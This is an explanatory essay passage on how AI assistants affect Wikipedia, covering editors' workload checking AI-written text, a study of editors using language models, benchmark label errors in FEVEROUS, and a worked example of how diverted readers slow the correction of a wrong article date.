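Some people also use assistants to write for Wikipedia, and volunteers then have to check the text. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, editors are spending time on huge amounts of AI-written text that may contain mistakes. A model can produce a page in a minute, but checking its claims against sources can take an hour.

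Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their edits. The experienced editors took on a wider range of work, such as searching for sources, writing code for articles and polishing text. They knew what other editors would object to and revised the model's output to avoid it, and their edits were generally well received. Newcomers relied on the model to make up for what they didn't know. They had to judge whether its text was accurate, neutral and properly sourced before they had learned how, and other editors rejected much of their work.

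The difference is plausible, but the study relied on editors' own accounts and didn't compare rejection rates, so it can't show how large the difference is. Only four of the 16 editors had been editing for two years or less, and one of those had already made more than 5,000 edits. Newcomers who don't use AI also have many of their edits reverted.

The longer-term worry is that AI assistants could disrupt how new editors learn. Editors have traditionally started with small jobs, such as fixing a typo or adding a reference, and learned the rules as they went. A newcomer who starts by submitting a whole AI-written article skips those jobs and may leave after the first rejection. An assistant could instead explain the rules and suggest a suitable small task, and Zhou and colleagues recommend tools that teach this way.

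At the time of that study, Wikipedia's editors hadn't agreed on norms for using language models. The ordinary policies still applied, including the requirement that readers be able to verify claims. One interviewee complained that models gave no sources. By June 2026, MediaPost's *Wikipedia Vs. Google Search* (2026) described Wikipedia as committed to staying "human-powered", even if that meant more work for its volunteers. Such a policy makes sense if editors' time is the scarcest resource, but a ban broad enough to cover tools like CLAIRE would waste some of that time.

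### When an assistant repeats a wrong page

Assistants also depend on these volunteers, because companies train models on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and assistants retrieve pages from both sites to answer questions. Claessens (2026), in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?*, notes that AI systems don't always send readers, contributors or income back. At the Wikimania conference in 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation presented a strategy to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots.

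Wikipedia's mistakes also affect tests of AI systems. Semnani and colleagues examined FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing automatic fact-checkers. They found that 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia conflict with something else on Wikipedia. A fact-checker that found the conflicting page and rejected the claim would be marked wrong, even if that page was correct.

The danger for ordinary users is that an assistant repeats an error while drawing away the readers who might have fixed it. Suppose Wikipedia has the wrong opening date for the Kelder Bridge, 1,000 people a month look up the date, and one in 1,000 readers of the article will notice the error and correct it. If some of those people instead ask an assistant that copies the date from the article, none of them will report the problem.

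| Share who read the article themselves | Average time until correction | People given the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 month | about 1,000 |
| 92% | 1.1 months | about 1,090 |
| 50% | 2 months | about 2,000 |
| 10% | 10 months | about 10,000 |

If a share s of people read the article and each reader has a probability q of correcting it, about 1/(q × s) people get the wrong date before somebody fixes it. An 8% loss of readers would raise that number only slightly, but a loss on the scale of Stack Overflow's would raise it greatly. An assistant that checked the article against other sources could give fewer people the wrong date, and one that reported the conflict to Wikipedia's editors could get the article corrected sooner for everyone.

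The table also assumes that every reader is equally likely to notice the error. If the local historians kept reading the article, it could lose 90% of its other readers and still be corrected just as quickly.
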